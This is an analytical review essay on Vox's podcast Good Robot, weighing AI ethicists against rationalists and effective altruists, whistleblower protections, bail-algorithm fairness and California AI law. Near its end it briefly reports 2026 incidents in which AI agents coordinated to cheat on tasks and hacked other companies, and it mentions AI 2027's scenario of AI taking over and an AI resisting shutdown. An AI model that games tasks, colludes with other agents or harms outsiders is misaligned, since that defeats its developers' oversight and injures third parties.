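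Mitchell's position is milder than the quarrel suggests. She told the senators that people disagree about which risks to put first, but that she believes "the solutions are largely the same". She proposes testing which training data leads to which behaviour, in controlled conditions and at increasing sizes, and then restricting the data accordingly. If a model is trained on bomb-making instructions, for example, developers should expect it to be able to produce such instructions.

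I don't think the overlap is quite as large as she hopes.

Her method works best when a model imitates something in its data, and she concedes that researchers disagree about whether models can go beyond that. Yudkowsky fears goals that a system picks up while being trained to succeed at tasks. The girl with the broom in the first episode learned to dump dirt on the floor from the praise she received, not by copying anyone. Better records of training text would help much less with a case like hers than with Buncefield.

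### Singer's drowning child

The distraction argument is most plausible when applied to money, because a donor can't give the same dollar twice. The third episode, *Let's fix everything*, is about effective altruists, who have thought harder than most people about where a dollar should go. It starts with a parable by the philosopher Peter Singer. In the version in Vox's *Peter Singer on the lives you can save* (2019), you are walking to work in your best suit and see a child drowning in a lake. You should of course save her, even though it will cost you hundreds of dollars in dry cleaning.

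Singer first published the argument in 1972. In its later, popular form it runs as follows:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If you can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything nearly as important, it is wrong not to.
3. By giving to aid agencies, you can prevent such suffering and death without sacrificing anything nearly as important.
4. So it is wrong not to give.

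The story of the child is meant to support the second premise. Singer adds that distance makes no moral difference, so a child abroad has the same claim on you as the one in the lake. Philosophy Talk's *Effective Altruism* asks whether people should really care more about far-away strangers than about their own community, which is one possible objection. Another is to the third premise, since aid sometimes fails. The argument is also extremely demanding. Once you have given, it applies again to your next few hundred dollars, and it stops only when giving would mean sacrificing something nearly as important as a life.

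Singer argues that you should help, but his argument doesn't cover whom to help first. Effective altruists add that you should compare the options and choose the one that does the most good. This is a new premise, but a fairly modest one, since few people would defend saving one child when the same money could save ten.

### From the lake to AI

The listing for Vox's podcast describes the movement's history in the episode as a shift from focusing on immediate charitable needs to also addressing existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Reasoning from Singer's lake example to a concern with existential risks takes several more steps, and his argument supports some of them much better than others.

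It supports the step to future people fairly well if those people are going to exist anyway. Someone who buries broken glass in a park shouldn't be excused because the child who steps on it hasn't been born yet. Extinction raises a harder question because it would prevent future people from existing. The child in the lake is already alive and will lose her life. Counting people who never exist as a comparable loss requires a separate premise, about which philosophers disagree sharply.

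The case for working on AI doesn't strictly need that premise, since about eight billion people are alive now. But it does need another one, that a small chance of saving many people is worth as much as the certainty of saving a few. Suppose a donor has $5 million and a good health charity can save a life for $5,000. The charity would save 1,000 people. To match it by preventing extinction, the donor's money would have to lower the probability by

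1,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.000000125,

or one in eight million. If one also counts a trillion people who might live in the future, one in a billion is enough. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the answer depends almost entirely on a guess. Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022) lists the limits of this kind of reckoning, known as expected value, among the topics that MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, discussed with the economist Tyler Cowen.

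The last step requires that AI be a serious danger and that the donor's money reduce it. A rescuer at the lake knows that pulling the child out will help her, but even well-informed people disagree about whether a given AI project makes things safer or more dangerous. The most contentious project is building AI itself, which the synopsis of Vox's *Good Robot #3* mentions. To defend that, one must believe that someone will build it regardless and that careful people should get there first. Altman told Musk something very similar in 2015, but nothing in Singer's argument supports these beliefs.

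### Donors and AI companies

Some of the movement's donors acted on that belief. In 2017 the foundation then named Open Philanthropy pledged $30 million to OpenAI, and its director joined OpenAI's board. The foundation spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded work on existential risk, led the first large investment in Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded with safety as its stated purpose. Bankman-Fried's FTX later put about $500 million into Anthropic.

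The people most worried about AI helped fund two of the companies racing to build it. They might answer that the companies would exist anyway and are safer because of these backers. That could be true, but it is very hard to check, and an investor in an AI company has an obvious reason to believe it, a conflict of interest that doesn't arise when donors buy malaria nets.

The movement's critics were worried about its reliance on a few donors before FTX collapsed. In August 2022, three months before the collapse, the physicist Michael Nielsen and Ajeya Cotra discussed in Clearer Thinking's *Critiquing Effective Altruism* (2022) how far the movement had centralised its money and ideas, and whether its habit of putting numbers on everything distorted its view. The second worry applies directly to the calculation above, in which a trillion possible people outweigh almost any number of actual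 people, including those like the man the police arrested for saying good morning.

Effective altruists count him equally with everyone else, then give priority to the larger group. Ethicists such as Mitchell and Buolamwini start with him and ask who harmed him and whether the same company is about to do it again. Singer leaves out the question of blame on purpose. In his story, a passerby has to save the child however she came to be in the water. Both groups are trying to prevent harm, but Longoria plays them one after the other, which lets a listener hear how little they agree on whose harm to count.

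## The final episode and the question of who defines the danger

Near the start of *Good Robot*, in the episode rebroadcast by The TED AI Show, Longoria says she feels "just along for the ride of whatever technologists decide to make". The final episode, *Who, me?*, is about whether people like her can do anything else. In its description, Vox asks how people can take control, and then whether they can.

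Podcast listings name two guests who have tried. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI. Before the episode came out, both were known for campaigns that don't fit neatly into the camps of the earlier episodes.

### Kokotajlo and the right to warn

Kokotajlo is close to the rationalists. He published forecasts on LessWrong before joining OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI governance. He left in April 2024 and told Vox the next month that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. After Kelsey Piper reported on these agreements for Vox, Altman said he was embarrassed by them.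 OpenAI released former employees from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked the companies for four commitments:

1. They won't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks.
2. They will set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation.
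3. They will let employees raise concerns in public, so long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. They won't punish an employee who discloses confidential information about risks after the other routes have failed.

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report something illegal, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. The dangers they listed ranged from entrenched inequality to human extinction, so an AI ethicist could have signed too. Three months later, Mitchell, whom Google had fired, asked the Senate for better whistleblower protections.

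The proposal works only if companies keep their promises even when doing so would hurt their business, and it does nothing about dangers that no employee has noticed. It is also an odd answer to the episode's title, because very few listeners work at OpenAI and could resign. They could still press legislators to turn the commitments into law, and Revanur's career is a more useful guide to that.

### Revanur and the bail algorithm

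Revanur founded Encode Justice in 2020, when she was 15, to oppose California's Proposition 25. The ballot measure would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments, which use a score to help decide who stays in jail before trial. She had read *Machine Bias*, ProPublica's 2016 investigation of one such tool. (Longoria now works at ProPublica.) Among defendants in a Florida county who were not charged with a new crime over the next two years, the tool had rated 45% of those who were Black as higher risk, compared with 23% of those who were white.

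The company behind the tool replied that a given score meant the same thing for defendants of either race. Both sides could be right, as an invented example shows. Two groups of 1,000 people each are awaiting trial. If released, 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second would be arrested again. In each group, the tool flags 70% of those people, and 70% of everyone it flags would be rearrested, so it seems to treat the groups alike. But in the first group it flags 350 people correctly and 150 wrongly, so 30% of the 500 who would not have been rearrested remain in jail. In the second it flags 210 correctly and 90 wrongly, so only about 13% of the 700 who would not have been rearrested remain in jail.

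Better programming wouldn't remove the conflict. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that an imperfect tool can't equalise all of these rates when the groups' underlying rates of rearrest differ, so somebody has to choose which kind of error to equalise. A statistician can explain that choice but has no special authority to make it for the people who will be jailed.

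This is the best reason for outsiders to help define what is dangerous about AI. It applies less well to whether a superintelligence would resist being switched off, because a vote can't change the answer. Voters can decide how much of that risk to accept, but they first need a decent estimate of it.

California voters rejected Proposition 25 by about 56% to 44%. The bail bond industry had paid for much of the campaign against it, so the result is weak evidence of what a group of students can achieve.

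In its later work, Encode moved towards the other camp. In 2024 it co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophes and to be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A narrower law that Encode also sponsored, SB 53, passed in September 2025, six months after *Good Robot*. It protects some employees of leading AI developers who report catastrophic risks, which is part of what Kokotajlo and his co-signatories had wanted.

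SB 53 also defines the danger. Under the law, a catastrophic risk means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit falls far outside that definition, and so would a thousand separate arrests like it. Legislators may well have been right to start with the largest disasters, since other laws already cover discrimination and wrongful arrest. But SB 53 doesn't help an employee who reports a biased model.

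### What Longoria said afterwards

Longoria discussed the series with Sean Illing on Vox's *The Gray Area* on 7 April 2025 and with Sherrell Dorsey on *TED Tech* on 18 April. Neither was a very demanding audience, since Illing was a colleague and TED had just rebroadcast her first episode.

TED's summary of the second interview, *AI, “normies,” and ethical consumption algorithms with Julia Longoria*, describes the divide between the camps as "ideological", which is half right. The camps disagree about whose harm to count first, which is a matter of values. But they also disagree about what AI systems will be able to do, and at least one camp is mistaken about that.

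The conversation also covered why algorithms could help ensure "ethical consumption" and better information. For a listener, this is more practical than resigning from OpenAI. People already buy coffee with a fair trade label, and software could in principle steer them towards AI products whose makers had paid for their training material. But someone would have to set the standard for such a label and inspect the companies, and shoppers can't see for themselves what went into a model.

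The summary's word "pilfering" fits companies that copied articles without asking, but it fits Vox's case less well because Vox Media agreed to let OpenAI use its archives. Vox Media's journalists hadn't agreed, though. Their union said in May 2024 that management had told them of the deal without warning and that they had serious concerns about it.

In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Under that ruling, a writer's complaint may depend more on how a company obtained the work than on what its model learned from it.

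### Who gets an interview

Altman and Musk appear in the first episode only in recordings, so neither gets to reply to Longoria's argument that they missed Yudkowsky's warning. The episode includes both an interview with Yudkowsky and old recordings of him, including one in which he answers whether he often feels lonely. Listeners therefore learn why he is afraid and how it has felt to be ignored, but they hear Altman mostly making grand remarks about the future.

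Longoria may well have asked both men for interviews, and chief executives often decline. But she mentions that people who worked at companies like OpenAI were at LessOnline. They had heard the warning and taken those jobs anyway, and one of them could have explained that decision better than any clip of Altman. Kokotajlo partly offers an insider's view, but because he resigned in protest, he is unlikely to give the most sympathetic account of those who stayed.

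Near the start of the first episode, a speaker makes the AI ethicists' case, calling existential risk "an enormous distraction" from the harm AI already does. The ethicists return to this argument at the end of the episode, before Longoria has named any of them. One calls Yudkowsky's ideas "word salad", and another worries about how AI can "kill us slowly". Longoria gives them plenty of time, including the longest of the four episodes, at 58 minutes. But coming after Yudkowsky does them some harm, because she introduces them as technologists who didn't accept his claims, which makes them sound like his critics. Buolamwini was measuring errors in commercial software, and her results didn't depend on his ideas.

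Among the named guests, Buolamwini also comes closest to being a victim, since face-detection software failed to detect her face. The listings for the second and fourth episodes don't name a legislator, a regulator or anyone like Williams. This matters most in an episode about taking control, because campaigners like Revanur need legislators to vote for their bills.

### How an outsider can judge experts

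The philosopher Alvin Goldman addressed a problem like Longoria's in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He argued that a novice who can't check two rival experts directly can still look at how well they argue, how many other experts agree with them, and their credentials, interests, biases and track records. A host who admits to being lost is well placed to do this in front of an audience, because she has no position to defend and can ask an expert to explain something again.

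Longoria is good at drawing out interests and biases, and she gives each camp room to argue. It is harder to judge a camp by how many people agree with it, because their views may come from the same source. At LessOnline she met one person after another who feared an AI apocalypse, and many had come to the idea through the same fan fiction or the same blog. Goldman warned that people who learned a view from someone else may add very little to that person's testimony.

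To see why, suppose that a thoughtful person is three times as likely to believe in a danger if it is real as if it isn't. If ten people reach the belief independently, the odds that the danger is real go up by a factor of 3^10, or 59,049. If nine of them would have followed the first whatever the truth, the odds go up by a factor of only 3. The rationalists pride themselves on thinking for themselves, so the right figure for them is somewhere in between. The ethicists are a small circle too, and several of them have written papers together. Their advantage is that outsiders can repeat their measurements, as the US government's standards institute more or less did for face recognition.

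Longoria could have found more independent witnesses. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. None of them owes his reputation to LessWrong. Hinton and Bengio have publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun thinks the fear is badly mistaken. Their disagreement means credentials alone can't settle the matter, but it also shows that the fear isn't confined to a subculture. The first episode, which traces the fear to Yudkowsky's blog, mentions none of the three.

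That omission points to the most serious objection to sorting people into camps by their life stories. In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, Metz, a New York Times technology reporter, compares religion with belief in the singularity, a point at which AI transforms the world beyond recognition. Another speaker objects, similarly, that this doesn't explain what the believers are thinking, and that a reporter has to understand the ideas to understand why they moved anyone.

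Longoria makes the same comparison, saying superintelligence has "some religious vibes" and playing Joe Rogan's exchange with Altman about whether Altman is trying to build God. Other interviewers have made it too. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) introduced his conversation with Kokotajlo by wondering whether people would merge with "some kind of machine god".

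The comparison may explain the fervour of a conference, but it has no bearing on whether the believers are right, because people can come to a true belief for bad reasons. The first episode describes Yudkowsky's hat and his followers, but Longoria also has Piper explain his claims plainly. She does much less to test those claims, and she gives little attention to track records, the one item on Goldman's list that a novice can check without understanding the science.

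In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast. His later project credits it with anticipating US controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. He is selecting his own successes there, and he also expected AI propaganda to transform politics faster than it seems to have done. Still, listeners can check the forecast against events, which they can't do with a bare p(doom) of 80 or 90%.

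### Vox as referee

Vox had ties to two of the parties it was judging. Its parent company's agreement with OpenAI gave it a reason to treat OpenAI leniently, and Longoria disclosed the agreement on air. Future Perfect's closeness to effective altruism gave it a reason to favour people who fear a catastrophe. Reason's *Kelsey Piper* (2025), an interview published the day after the third episode, described Piper's section of Vox as "effective altruism-inspired" and praised her as knowledgeable and reasonable. In the first episode, listeners hear only that Future Perfect covers neglected issues that might matter greatly, and Longoria doesn't mention its grant from Bankman-Fried.

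The evidence of favouritism towards OpenAI is weak. Piper's story about the exit agreements came out less than two weeks before Vox Media announced the deal, and the series that followed was hardly flattering to the company. The tie to effective altruism is harder to dismiss because it affects who explains what. Piper is the main interpreter of the rationalists in the first episode, and her reporting had drawn on the case of Kokotajlo, a guest in the last. Mitchell and Buolamwini had no comparable friend on either team. Longoria could have addressed much of this by adding a sentence about Future Perfect to the one about OpenAI.

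Published reviews of *Good Robot* are hard to find, as are replies from rationalists, ethicists or effective altruists, so Longoria seems to have faced few of these objections in public.

### Tests since the series ended

On 3 April 2025, 12 days after the final episode, Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and, in one of two endings, kills nearly everyone. In the scenario, AI overtakes the best human researchers in 2027, so readers will soon be able to check that prediction. *AI 2027* fits the rationalists' claim that superintelligence may come soon, but its writers were already committed to that claim, and it relies on projected speed-ups of AI research. An ending in which people lose control also isn't evidence that they would. The incidents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, which Yudkowsky and his co-authors have described, bear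 more directly on whether people can keep control. Agents that coordinate to cheat on tasks are pursuing something their developers didn't want, as he warned, though they resemble the girl with the broom more than a paperclip maximizer.

The ethicists can also cite those incidents, since the agents hacked other companies and ethicists have long asked who is responsible for such harm. But the incidents are awkward for ethicists who treated talk of dangerous AI as mostly salesmanship. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how people live and work. They expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations adapt than by what it can do, and they doubt that superintelligence is a useful way to think about its future. They recommend making society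 more resilient, which is closer to Mitchell's programme than to Yudkowsky's call to stop building. Their essay makes an argument without testing it, so it can't show that the rationalists are wrong about superintelligence. It does show that someone can reject predictions of apocalypse and still think AI is important, a position that is easy to miss when the choice is between Yudkowsky and people who call his ideas word salad.
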